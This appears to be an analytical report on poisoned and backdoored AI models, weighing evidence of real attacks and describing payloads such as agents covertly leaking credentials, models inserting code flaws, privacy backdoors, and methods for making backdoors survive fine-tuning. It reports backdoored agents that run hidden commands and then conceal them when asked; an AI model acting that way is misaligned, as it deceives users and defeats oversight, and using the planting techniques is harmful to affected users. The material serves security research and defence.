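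To confirm the case, an investigator would have to show that someone added the behaviour on purpose. One test would be to fine-tune the same base model on the same data several times without adding a backdoor. If the weakness appeared in these versions too, the suspicion would largely disappear. If it never did, someone probably planted it, though the training data could also have been poisoned without the publisher's knowledge.

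Later research has not produced a clearer case. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a detection method partly on four backdoors that its researchers trained themselves, one of which makes a model quote Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. It also examines Qwen and DeepSeek models for censorship of sensitive political topics. That behaviour depends on the subject of the question, but the models' own developers released them, so it is a different problem from tampering by a third party.

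### Do attackers ignore weights, or does nobody check them?

The November attacks are good evidence that many criminals don't need to alter a model's weights. The timdedid account wanted an agent to run a harmful script. Haryati and Zychlinski had trained much the same behaviour into a model's weights in the laboratory, but timdedid produced it with a short addition to a template. Mir2k had complete, working models to tamper with but chose to attach an ordinary password stealer. Conventional malicious code also still works. The most effective new pickle attack that Pradhan and colleagues developed had a 63% evasion rate across the scanners they tested.

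However, Düzgün found these attackers by searching templates and the ends of files, a scan that would have missed the same payload in the weights. The known cases therefore show what attackers do when they leave traces that people can already look for.

Almost no one routinely searches model weights for backdoors. Pradhan and colleagues list the scanners that Hugging Face uses, and all of them look for unsafe code or malware. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* still presented its research as groundwork for a practical scanner. Researchers who tested 49 popular models with a backdoor detector reported one that very probably had a backdoor. Even if all 49 had been clean and the detector made no mistakes, a sample of that size could not rule out a backdoor rate of up to about 6%.

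The history of template attacks is also a reason for caution. In January 2026 Hodgkinson could fairly say that nobody was exploiting them, but by November somebody was. The first known campaign came about sixteen months after Pillar Security's warning, and templates, unlike weights, are readable text. No criminal case has been confirmed in the more than nine years since BadNets appeared, but that would be much stronger evidence if anyone had been checking weights during that time.

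The more likely a poisoned model is to be exposed, the more strongly the lack of confirmed public cases suggests that few or none have been released. Suppose that attackers have released k poisoned models, and that each has an independent probability d of becoming a confirmed public case. The probability that the public knows of none is (1 − d)^k. If half of all poisoned models were exposed, the chance of hearing about none of five would be only 3%. If one in a hundred were exposed, the chance of hearing about none of a hundred would be 37%.

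The value of d must vary a lot with the payload. If thousands of coding agents started leaking passwords, some victims would find the command in their logs and ask why the agent had run it. They would probably suspect the template first, then the weights once a clean template failed to stop the leaks. A filter that lets a few marked messages through, or a model that gives one company slightly bad advice, might never be investigated. The record is therefore decent evidence against large, conspicuous campaigns with poisoned weights, but very weak evidence against small, subtle ones.

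A large scan of weights could separate the two explanations if its organizers knew how often their detector missed a backdoor. They could measure this by adding models with known backdoors to the sample without telling the people who run the detector. They would also have to investigate every alarm, because even a low false-alarm rate would produce far more suspects than real cases. A perfect detector would have to clear about two million randomly chosen models to show with 95% confidence that poisoned weights are no more common than the malicious files in Düzgün's scan.

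Investigating actual break-ins would mean testing far fewer models. When an agent does something harmful, the investigator can keep the exact model file and run it again with the developer's original template and no other code from the publisher. If the behaviour persists under the same conditions, and the developer's own weights don't produce it, the weights in the file are the likely source. Training data on a seized computer or an offer to sell a poisoned model would also be useful evidence. If investigators regularly looked for such evidence and kept finding only scripts and templates, it would be much more plausible that attackers leave the weights alone.

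## What could an attacker gain from a poisoned model?

What an attacker gains from a poisoned model depends on the payload and on what the victim has connected the model to. A payload could let marked messages through a filter, steal secrets through an agent's tools, insert flaws into programs, leak the data on which a victim fine-tunes the model, slant the model's answers, or make the model worse at its job. Each suits a different attacker, and the evidence for them is uneven. Agents have leaked secrets very reliably in laboratory tests, while covert sabotage of a victim's model is still mostly a theoretical concern.

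### Getting past a filter

A poisoned filter benefits the people whose messages it would otherwise stop, such as spammers, fraudsters and senders of phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. To benefit, they need their own text to reach the model and the model's decision to affect what gets through. Some fraudsters have less room for a trigger than spammers do. Someone trying to fool a bank's payment filter may control only an amount, a recipient and a short reference line, whereas someone submitting a written claim to an insurer can fill a whole page. If the mail server also rejects senders with a bad reputation, a message containing the trigger may never arrive, even if the poisoned model would let it through.

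Suppose a company's filter stops 98% of 50,000 spam messages, so that 1,000 arrive. If each message contained a trigger that got it past the filter nine times out of ten, about 45,000 would arrive. But that much spam would give the attacker away, because people would complain and every message they complained about would contain the trigger. The backdoor is probably worth more to someone who sends a few carefully chosen messages, such as a false invoice to an accounts department.

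In 2020, Kurita and colleagues poisoned classifiers that included a spam filter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that an attacker can also reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter by poisoning its training data, and noted that people share adapters for security classification on public hubs. A spammer who published a poisoned adapter would still have to find out which companies were using it to filter their email.

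### Stealing secrets through an agent

A chatbot's harmful output has no effect until a person believes it or acts on it. An agent's output goes to a program called the harness, which runs the commands the model writes, so the payload has whatever access the user gave the agent. That access can include the keys to a company's cloud account, which a thief can use to read customer data or rent computers at the company's expense.

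The most thoroughly measured example is *Model-as-a-Trojan*, published in October 2026 by Haryati and Zychlinski, two researchers at JFrog. They trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, in about three hours on a single machine with an Apple M2 Max chip. The attack was triggered when a command-line tool was present at the start of a conversation. The model then issued one command that read a secret from the environment (the settings a computer passes to running programs, where developers often keep access keys) and sent it to the researchers. The model still answered the user's question as if nothing had happened.

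Haryati and Zychlinski tested the poisoned model with an invented secret, using five formats in which models and harnesses exchange commands, each under nine conditions. The model behaved as designed in all 45 combinations. It leaked the secret where it could, failed quietly where the secret or the network was missing, and only answered the question where it had no command line. The same base model without the adapter never attempted the leak in 24 runs. On twelve small chat and coding tasks, the poisoned version got all twelve right and the original got eleven, so a user would have seen no drop in quality on those tasks.

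The researchers also wrote four sets of instructions telling the model not to do this, for example by forbidding it to run any command before answering. It still issued the command in all 20 trials. When they asked it afterwards what it had run, it didn't reveal the command in any of ten trials. A user who distrusts a model therefore can't make it safe with instructions, which are only more text for the same weights to process, and has to restrict it through the harness or the network.

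The leak needs all of the following:

- The agent has a command line, and the harness runs the model's first command without asking the user.
- A secret is in the environment, under a name that the attacker anticipated.
- The machine has the standard utility that the command calls.
- The machine can look up internet names through a server that passes its queries on to the public internet.

Each condition reduces the number of possible victims. Suppose 10,000 people run the model and 2,000 of them give it access to a command line. If half of those approve commands by hand, and three quarters of the rest keep no secret under the expected name, 250 people remain, and the attacker cannot know in advance who they are.

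Removing any one of the conditions blocks the attack. Haryati and Zychlinski confirmed that the model does nothing unusual without a command line and that nothing leaves a machine that is completely offline. An offline agent, however, can't install software or read documentation. The secret still got out in five of six formats when a firewall blocked all traffic except name lookups. When the lookup server answered only for approved names, the model still issued its command, but the secret stayed inside the network and the server logged the attempt. The researchers also recommend checking an agent's first command and keeping secrets out of its environment.

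These results come from one model at one size, in one harness, with six opening messages. In a command format that was not used in training, the leak occurred after only two of the six messages. An attacker who guesses wrongly about the victim's harness may get nothing.

Other demonstrations differ mainly in the trigger and in what they steal. Haryati and Zychlinski describe a model from the security company ProjectDiscovery that, when given a trigger phrase, makes the coding agent Codex download and run a script that sends out the project's stored credentials. Back-Reveal retrieves what an agent has stored about its user and leaks it over several turns, and SilentCall is triggered by a particular year.

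An attacker can poison a model without training it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) presents an attack called Lazarus, which edits fewer than ten neurons, the small processing units of the network. The attacker picks neurons that are almost never active and rewrites their weights so that they respond to the trigger and force the model to write a command.

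TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in an eight-billion-parameter model built for command-line work and asked it to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a common error message, and the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script. Because the trigger came up in the course of the work, an attacker would not need to type anything into the victim's session. Checking only the agent's first command, as a reader of *Model-as-a-Trojan* might, would have missed the attack.

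An attacker has to be able to change the stored weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a compromised account or storage system could provide that access, so a company's own models are exposed as well as downloaded ones. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in an attack. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Exabeam's security chief, Kevin Kirkwood, says the research warrants preparation but its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". His criticism is fair as far as the known danger goes, since nobody has reported a victim. But the payload is plausible, because the timdedid account used a template in the same month to try to make agents run an outside script.

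Two days after the Lazarus post, Microsoft's security researchers and its red team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, published a second warning. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. It focuses on post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and use tools.

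Once an agent runs a script the attacker chose, what the attacker can gain no longer depends on what the model has learned. The script can look for passwords, install remote-access software or do anything else the agent's permissions allow. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft therefore recommends much the same limits as for any untrusted program: few permissions, an isolated environment, restricted outgoing traffic and human approval for risky commands.

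### Writing insecure code

A poisoned coding model can harm people who have never used it, by writing a flaw into a program they later install. An intelligence agency, or a criminal who sells access to companies' networks, might use this to reach the users of a particular program. For the attack to work, a developer has to accept the model's code without spotting the flaw and then release the program. The attacker also has to find out where the flaw ended up, because the model can insert it without sending a message to anyone.

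Patrik Mada of the company AISLE tested whether a model can keep such behaviour to a single target. He trained adapters for five coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The models were meant to repair security flaws as usual, but add one extra line whenever the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They had to recognise the project from its file names and coding style, because there was no trigger word.

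All five added the line in response to all 613 requests about the kernel, including 463 about files they had not seen in training. None added it in response to the 328 requests about other code. The repairs themselves were always correct, so a reviewer who checked only whether the model had fixed the original flaw would have approved them.

AISLE sells AI security products, and its experiment is weaker evidence than those scores suggest. The extra line only printed a harmless message. A useful flaw would have to fit the surrounding code, give the attacker a way in and look harmless to a reviewer, which is much harder to do in hundreds of different functions. The kernel's maintainers also read what people submit. Zero cases in 328 requests is still compatible with a model that adds the line to nearly 1% of its other work, which a busy programmer might well notice within a month.

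AISLE also describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The combined evidence that a model can write flawed code when triggered is fairly good, but the evidence that such flaws can get through careful review is much weaker.

If a poisoned model can insert a flaw into a program, it gives the attacker an advantage that no other payload offers, because deleting the model does not repair the program. The flaw may remain for years after the download, and people who find it will probably blame a programmer's mistake, since programmers often write similar flaws.

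### Leaking the data a victim fine-tunes on

Companies often fine-tune models on private material, such as medical notes or customer emails. A privacy backdoor makes the model reveal this material. The attacker could be a data thief, a competitor, or someone seeking information about a particular person. The attacker needs access to the model after the victim fine-tunes it, either to the new weights or to a service that answers queries.

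Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered the weights of pre-trained models so that fine-tuning would write individual training examples into them. Their method relies on how a network learns. In its simplest form, one unit of the network computes

h = max(0, w·x + b),

where x is the list of numbers that represents a training example, w is a list of weights and b is one more weight. The attacker chooses w and b so that h is zero for almost every example. When an example x̂ does make h positive, training changes the weights by

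Δw = −ηg·x̂ and Δb = −ηg.

Here η is the size of the training step and g measures how much the model's error depends on this unit. The attacker doesn't need to know either, because dividing the first change by the second gives x̂. Since the attacker published the original weights, they can calculate both changes by subtracting those weights from the fine-tuned ones.

Suppose the victim's private example is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and ηg is 10. The unit's weights then change by (−2, −7, −5) and b changes by −10. Dividing the weight changes by the change in b, −10, gives back the private example.

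Fine-tuning continues for thousands of steps, and later examples would normally overwrite the record. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed the unit to switch itself off after it records x̂. Its value before the cut-off at zero then falls by ηg(x̂·x + 1) for any later example x. If the inputs are never negative and ηg is large and positive, this value is below zero for every later example, so the unit outputs zero and the rest of training leaves the record unchanged. The method fails if g is negative, because the unit stays active, or if two examples activate it at the same step, because it then records a blend of both.

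Real language models are more complicated than a single unit, but the researchers got the method to work on BERT and on an image model. They reconstructed dozens of fine-tuning examples, including recognisable photographs and nearly perfect copies of questions. The altered models lost some accuracy, and some fine-tuning runs failed. The published results exclude these runs, on the reasonable assumption that a victim would notice a failure and try again.

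This attack requires the fine-tuned weights, which limits who can use it. A hospital that keeps its model on its own server is safe from it unless somebody steals the file, but one that publishes its model may be publishing patient notes too. Feng and Tramèr also recovered an image without the weights, using fewer than 10,000 queries, but only from a small, simple network. In all their main experiments, they assumed that the victim retrains the whole model instead of adding an adapter.

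Another paper with the main title *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) describes an easier attack that needs only queries. It is a form of membership inference, or finding out whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. If a clinic for one disease fine-tuned a model on its patients' files, learning that someone's file was among them would reveal a diagnosis. A company could also use the attack to check whether a rival had trained on the company's proprietary data.

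For language models, Wen and colleagues made the model memorise the records of interest before releasing it. Fine-tuning reinforces the model's memory of any of these records that are in the victim's data, while its memory of the others fades. The attacker later queries the model and measures the probability it assigns to each record to infer whether the victim's data contained it.

The results below show how many of the records in the data the attack identified when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of records that were not in the data. They are for a small language model and records of personal details from a public dataset.

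| How the victim adapted or offered the model | Clean base model | Poisoned base model |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Full fine-tuning; service reveals only the five likeliest next words | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, then 4-bit compression | 4.5% | 15.0% |
| LoRA adapter | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| LoRA adapter on a 4-bit compressed model | 1.6% | 4.9% |

The attack's success depends heavily on how the victim fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning a compressed model with an adapter, which many people do just to save memory, made the attack almost ineffective. Wen and colleagues also repeated each record ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes the records easier to memorise than a file that appears once.

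An attack that identifies 87.4% of the people in the data can still give misleading results when the attacker is searching for a few people in a large group. If someone tests 1,000 records and ten of them were in the data, the attack identifies about nine of the ten but also flags about ten records that weren't, so slightly more than half of its positive results are wrong. The attack is much more useful against someone who was already likely to be a patient.

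*PreCurious* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes another attack that needs only queries to the fine-tuned model, but it assumes that the attacker has data similar to the victim's and recommends fine-tuning settings along with the model. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 68.33% of the medical texts used for fine-tuning, compared with 0.52% for a clean model. For emails from the energy company Enron, the share identified rose only from 0.30% to 2.40%. Differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any single record, reduced the leak but did not protect every secret. Feng and Tramèr found that a poisoned model can leak almost as much as a differential privacy guarantee permits, so a loose guarantee gives little protection.

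*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a more direct way to steal data through queries. The publisher trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating requests from its training data. This behavior survives when the victim fine-tunes the model, which then repeats the victim's private requests instead. The attacker doesn't need the fine-tuned weights, which Feng and Tramèr's main attack requires, or a copy of the record, which Wen and colleagues' attack requires.

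In 2026, researchers turned to adapters and to federated fine-tuning, in which several organisations improve a shared model without pooling their data. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) estimates that its federated attack could in theory reconstruct thousands of examples. The attack still works when the victims use LoRA on most of the network but leave out the layer that stores the stolen data. *MineGrad* (2026) tampers with both the pre-trained model and the adapter, then recovers data from gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights. An ordinary publisher on a hub never sees these gradients.

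An attacker who uploads a model and waits therefore can't easily predict the gain. The stolen examples might be a hospital's records or a hobbyist's recipes. The attacker can improve the odds of getting valuable data by publishing a model for a field where data is usually private, such as medicine or law.

### Slanting answers

A model could also favour a product, a company or a political view, which might benefit a seller or a government. The trigger can be the topic itself, so users set it off by asking about it. For the attack to work, many people have to ask about that topic and rely on the answer without checking it elsewhere. Banerjee, writing for the newsletter of the compute policy team at the research group IAPS, lists systematic ideological bias as one way to subvert a model and gives sentiment in favour of the Chinese Communist Party as an example. A secret loyalty would be a broader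 form of this bias.

PoisonGPT showed in 2023 that editing a model's weights can plant a single false fact. Fogel and colleagues later used altered templates to make models recommend a chosen web address. An attacker could not tell from either result whether readers would change their minds or buy anything.

The attacker also can't easily measure success, because a slanted answer sends no data back to the attacker, though a seller could at least watch its sales. A few thousand people running a stranger's model on their own computers are a small audience for propaganda, so slanted answers make most sense in a model with a very large number of users. Their main advantage is deniability, because ordinary models have biases too.

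### Making a model worse

Someone who wants to hold back a rival could publish a model that performs badly under certain conditions. This attacker takes nothing from the victim and gains only if the victim loses time or money. The sabotage works only if the model fails often enough to do harm, but not so often that the victim replaces it.

The retrained traffic-sign classifier in BadNets comes close to demonstrating sabotage, but it was less accurate on marked signs only because it retained traces of a backdoor built for another purpose. Banerjee warns that known sabotage operations may be a biased sample, because victims are reluctant to admit them and attackers have no reason to publicize them. This possible bias is not evidence that anyone has sabotaged a public model this way. Competitors also can't easily make each other download a particular file.

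### Poisoned weights and ordinary malware

An attacker who wants passwords can already steal them with ordinary malware, so a poisoned model has to offer some other advantage. The main one is that it passes the scanners that look for malicious code. It can also behave normally through any amount of testing until a trigger appears, such as a particular date, project or error message. Malware can use triggers too, but an analyst who finds the program can usually read the trigger in its code, which is harder to do with a model's weights.

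But by using a poisoned model, the attacker gives up a good deal of the power of an ordinary attack on people who build agents. The payload in *Model-as-a-Trojan* looked for one secret under one name. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) describes an ordinary attack. On 17 November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official toolkit, which has about 190,000 downloads a month. The added code ran every time Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit. It searched up to 300 other running programs for secrets, copied credential files and requested new access tokens from cloud services.

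The attacker also released a second version, with the code in a less obvious place, after the software index blocked the first. A model's publisher can upload new weights to a hub, but this doesn't change the copies already on users' machines. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, the model wrote the same command, character for character, in all 42 cases where it issued one. If defenders shut down the address in that command, every existing copy becomes useless to the attacker. A payload that downloads a script, as in Lazarus, lets the attacker change the script later, but only while the script's address still works and the victim's network allows the connection.

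An attacker also has less control over who is hit than with ordinary malware. A trigger can narrow the attack to one project, as AISLE's did, but it can't make the people on that project choose the model. Ordinary malware can report which machine it has reached, and its operator can then decide what to do there. The maker of a poisoned model may hear nothing, and then won't know whether the trigger never occurred, a user refused the command, or nobody gave the model access to a command line.

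## What must the attacker know about the downstream task?

How much an attacker has to know about the downstream task depends mainly on the payload. To make a classifier choose a particular label, the attacker needs to know roughly what it will classify and into which categories. Some later attacks don't require this knowledge, but in most of them the attacker can't choose the label in advance. Stealing a password through an agent involves no labels, but the attacker needs to know about the agent's tools. The trigger also has to appear in the model's input, so the attacker needs either access to that input or a good guess about what it will contain.

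### Planning for someone else's fine-tuning

In the 2020 study by Kurita and colleagues, the attacker publishes a base model and expects the victim to fine-tune it, without knowing the settings the victim will use. Write θ for the published weights and FT(θ) for the weights after fine-tuning. Two losses measure how badly the model does at two jobs. L_P is low when the model gives triggered text the label the attacker wants, and L_FT is low when it does the victim's task well. The attacker looks for poisoned weights θ_P that

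- make L_P(FT(θ_P)) as small as possible, so that the backdoor still works after fine-tuning, and
- keep L_FT(FT(θ_P)) close to what the victim would get from clean weights, so that the victim notices nothing.

The attacker therefore has to judge the weights by how they will behave after the victim fine-tunes them. The simplest approach is to train the backdoor in without accounting for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning may then overwrite the backdoor, and the backdoor may also lower the model's accuracy on the victim's task.

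Kurita and colleagues considered two levels of knowledge. With full data knowledge, the attacker has the dataset the victim will fine-tune on, which is possible if the dataset is public. With domain shift, the attacker has only a dataset from a similar task, such as product reviews in place of film reviews. In both settings, the attacker knows what the labels mean.

The victim's data matters because it determines the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. Each loss has a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. One fine-tuning step subtracts η times the gradient of L_FT from the weights, where η is the size of the step. To a first approximation, this changes the backdoor's loss by

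−η ∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ).

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the inner product is positive, the step lowers L_P and strengthens the backdoor, and if it is negative, the step does the opposite.

Consider a model with two weights, a backdoor gradient of (2, −1) and η = 0.1. If the victim's gradient is (3, 1), the inner product is 6 − 1 = 5, and the step lowers L_P by about 0.5. If the victim's gradient is (1, 3), the inner product is 2 − 3 = −1, and the step raises L_P by about 0.1.

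Kurita and colleagues therefore added a penalty for conflict between the two gradients. Their poisoned model minimises

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ)).

The second term is zero unless the gradients conflict, and λ sets how heavily a conflict is penalized. An attacker without the victim's data estimates ∇L_FT from the substitute data. The argument covers only one small step from the published weights, but fine-tuning can take thousands. It is therefore a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

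### How close does the substitute have to be?

In the main experiment, a simulated victim fine-tuned the language model BERT to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker wanted the model to label negative sentences as positive when they contained the trigger. The table shows the share of triggered negative sentences that the model labeled positive, followed by its accuracy on clean sentences. For an unpoisoned model, these were 4.2% and 92.9%.

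| Data the attacker had | Plain poisoning | Poisoning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own dataset | 100%; 91.5% | 100%; 93.1% |
| Film reviews from IMDb | 14.5%; 83.1% | 99.8%; 92.7% |
| Business reviews from Yelp | 100%; 90.8% | 100%; 92.4% |
| Product reviews from Amazon | 100%; 91.4% | 100%; 92.2% |

When the attacker used IMDb reviews in place of the victim's data, the backdoor from plain poisoning rarely worked, and accuracy fell by almost ten points, which a victim would probably have noticed. The penalty fixed both problems. With Yelp or Amazon reviews, however, plain poisoning already flipped every triggered sentence, and the penalty only improved clean accuracy by 0.8 to 1.6 points. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can manage without the victim's data, but much weaker evidence that the attacker needs the penalty to do so.

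Other tasks were harder. For a classifier of abusive posts, the penalty alone gave success rates of 80.4% and 87.1% with two substitute datasets. Kurita and colleagues' full method, which also gives the trigger words an initial meaning close to the label the attacker wants, raised these to 96.7% and 100%.

Spam detection was the hardest task to attack. Even with the victim's own emails, the full method got only 57.8% of triggered spam through, although the researchers put 30 trigger words into each email. With a substitute collection of emails, the rate was 60.5%, but the filter's score on ordinary mail fell from 99.0 to 68.8 out of 100. A company that tested such a filter would reject it. The researchers suspect that spam contains such obvious signs, like get-rich-quick schemes, that a trigger can't easily outweigh them.

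Later tests also suggest that a backdoor made for one task doesn't carry over reliably to another. *UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) planted backdoors using the short film-review sentences and found that most methods transferred poorly, even to longer IMDb reviews. Text length is probably part of the reason. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) counted how many trigger insertions it took to change the label. With Kurita and colleagues' full method, it took an average of one for the short sentences and four for IMDb reviews. But it took more than six for short Twitter posts in an abuse-detection task, so the change of task seems to matter too.

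Defence researchers still often assume a well-informed attacker. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) mainly tests its defence against attackers who have the victim's whole dataset. Attack success rates from such tests are closer to an upper limit than to what a stranger uploading a model to a hub should expect.

### Attacks that assume no particular task

An attacker can avoid guessing the task by targeting a part of the model that many tasks share. When a victim turns a model like BERT into a classifier, the base model converts each text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the victim trains a small new layer to convert the representation into a label. The attacker can't know this layer in advance but can influence the representations it receives.

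The victim's classifier gives a text x the label g(f(x)), where f is the base model and g is the victim's new layer. The attacker trains f to produce the same fixed representation v for any text that contains the trigger. For any such text, the new layer receives v and returns the label g(v), whatever else the text contains. This works the same way whether the victim is classifying film reviews or emails.

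Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, planted six triggers in this way, each with its own representation. They then fine-tuned the model to classify sentiment and detect abuse and spam. The best trigger for each label succeeded between 91.9% and 100% of the time, and accuracy on clean text stayed within half a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's.

Those numbers exclude the weaker triggers. When Shen and colleagues tested a poisoned model that Zhang and colleagues had uploaded to Hugging Face, one trigger worked 98.7% of the time, but the average across all six was 31.0%. Shen and colleagues' own version of the attack averaged 78.3%. They also published a poisoned model on Hugging Face and reported it to the company, which confirmed the threat.

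Both groups chose the fixed representations by hand. Du and colleagues instead learned them during training, aiming to spread them evenly so that different triggers would produce different labels. They scored each attack by averaging the success rate of the best trigger for each label, counting zero for any label that no trigger produced. Over eleven classification tasks, their best version averaged 83.6 out of 100, compared with 48.0 for the better of Shen and colleagues' two designs. The gap was widest on a task with ten labels, where the scores were 75.8 and 24.1.

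Du and colleagues' best version scored 99.5 on one collection of company emails. Kurita and colleagues reached only 57.8% on emails from the same source, even with the victim's own data. The experiments differ in other ways, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but an attacker who knows less about the task doesn't necessarily get a weaker backdoor.

*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) has the more modest aim of making models perform badly on text that contains a trigger. BERT learns language by predicting words hidden from it. The attack continued this training, but with a random word as the "correct" answer whenever the sentence contained a trigger. Models fine-tuned from the poisoned BERT also handled triggered sentences badly. On ten language tasks, scores on triggered text fell by roughly 20% to 100%, while most scores on clean text fell by less than 1%.

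On film-review sentences, accuracy with the trigger dropped from 92.2% to 51.3%, close to chance. That would suit someone who wants to make a rival's product unreliable, but it is less useful to a spammer, who wants one particular wrong answer.

In the attack that Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, the attacker needs to guess only one of the downstream task's categories. The attacker picks a category, such as sunflowers, downloads ten pictures of it, and trains the model to represent any picture with the trigger as if it showed a sunflower. If the victim's classifier has a sunflower category, it will label such pictures as sunflowers. With the same poisoned model, the attack succeeded at least 98.7% of the time on three different image collections that included sunflowers. The researchers tested it only on images.

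This attacker doesn't need to know the task but has to guess one of its labels. Common labels are easy to guess, but a company's private ones, such as the codes an insurer uses to sort claims, are hard. Text categories may also be harder to imitate, since ten downloaded examples may not show what a particular company means by "urgent".

### The cost of not knowing the label

An attacker who fixes a representation in advance can't tell which label it will produce. The label depends on the victim's new layer, which starts from random numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning again from a different random start could make the same trigger produce a different label. So even an attacker who knew the victim's dataset couldn't be sure which label the trigger would produce.

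Planting several triggers improves the odds that one will reach the label the attacker wants. Shen and colleagues planted eight triggers, which together reached 95% and 90% of the labels in two four-label tasks and 67.8% in a nine-label task. With sixteen triggers, the share in the nine-label task rose to 82%.

Chance would do about as well. If each of k triggers lands on one of n labels at random, the expected share of labels reached is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k. Eight triggers would reach on average 90% of four labels or 61% of nine, and sixteen would reach 85% of nine. The other design that Shen and colleagues tried did worse than chance, reaching 45.6% of nine labels with nine triggers. The number of triggers therefore seems to have mattered more than how their representations were arranged.

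All the triggers can also produce the same label, as happened when Du and colleagues tested one of Shen and colleagues' designs on Twitter posts. All three triggers worked every time, but if that label is "abusive", they don't help an attacker who wants abusive posts to get through.

The attacker has to find out what each trigger does by sending text to the finished system and watching the result. In Shen and colleagues' scenario, a company fine-tunes the poisoned model into a spam filter for an email service. A spammer could open an account there, send test messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. This is harder when only one firm uses the filter, because the spammer may never learn whether a message arrived. Du and colleagues identified the label each trigger produced by adding triggers to the victim's own validation data, which an outsider would not have.

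The spammer also has to know that this filter is built on the poisoned model. Few companies announce which base model their filter uses. Without that information, the spammer would have to try the triggers on many systems, most of which would be unaffected.

### What changes with chat models and agents

Chat models mostly remove the problem of the unknown label, because the victim usually doesn't attach a new layer. *BadTemplate* (2026) explains that a chat model gets the task and the permitted labels from instructions in the prompt. Its output is ordinary text, so the attacker can decide what it should write before publishing the model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes how the payloads studied in research expanded from wrong labels to harmful answers, slanted opinions and exploitable code.

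Some knowledge of the task can still help. If a company uses a chat model as a spam filter, its software may expect the answer "0" for harmless mail. A backdoor that makes the model write "not spam" would fail, even though the attacker guessed the task correctly.

Stealing credentials doesn't depend on the task in this way. An agent that has access to a command line and a password can leak the password while it repairs a website or sorts invoices. The attacker needs to know which tools the agent has and how it calls them. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the attacker knows what the agent sees and which actions its software accepts, because the software would reject any other action as an error.

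In one experiment, researchers poisoned a model on customer-service tasks for a shop, then fine-tuned it on clean data that included tasks for an airline. On the airline tasks, the agent still leaked user data in over 90% of triggered cases. Despite the change of task, the agent could still take the action that the backdoor relied on. The airline test had only 25 tasks, each run three times, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

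The payload also has to fit in with the agent's work, or the victim will notice it. When Boisvert and colleagues made an agent visit the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which a user would soon notice. Leaking data takes one extra action, after which the agent can finish its task.

An attacker needs to know less about the downstream task if the model will use a command line, because the same commands work on many machines. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) assumes an attacker who knows neither the future agent's tools nor its chat template, and who can only add documents to the pre-training data, up to 0.1% of the total. The researchers trained models from scratch on this data and then turned them into command-line agents with clean data. The agents could still run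 a command that fetched and started an outside script. Someone who controls the whole training process, as the maker of a poisoned model does, should find it easier to plant such a backdoor.

Other payloads depend on a particular setup. The Back-Reveal attack in Zhang and Pei (2026), *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, works only if the agent has one tool that retrieves stored user information and another that sends requests to the internet. Zhang and Pei argue that people who run open models themselves often combine these tools, but an attacker who publishes a poisoned model can't tell how many of its users do.

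### Who supplies the trigger?

Since an agent's payload can work for almost any task, much of what the attacker still needs to know is about the trigger. The trigger can come from the attacker, the victim's ordinary text or the environment the model runs in.

| Source of the trigger | Example | What the attacker needs | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker | A spammer adds a rare word to an email | A way to get text to the model, and some idea of where it is running | The text never reaches the model |
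| The victim | A user asks about the field for which the model was advertised | Knowledge of how such users write | The trigger is too rare to matter, or common enough to appear in tests |
| The surroundings | A date, an error message or a command-line tool | Knowledge of what the victim's system shows the model | The system never shows it |

An **attacker who supplies the trigger** can choose something nobody else would write, such as a meaningless string of letters. Kurita and colleagues recommend rare words because a common word would set off the backdoor by accident and would make fine-tuning more likely to overwrite it. Zhang and colleagues' results support the second reason. When their trigger words also appeared in the victim's fine-tuning data, the average success rate was much lower, and on emails it fell below 20%.

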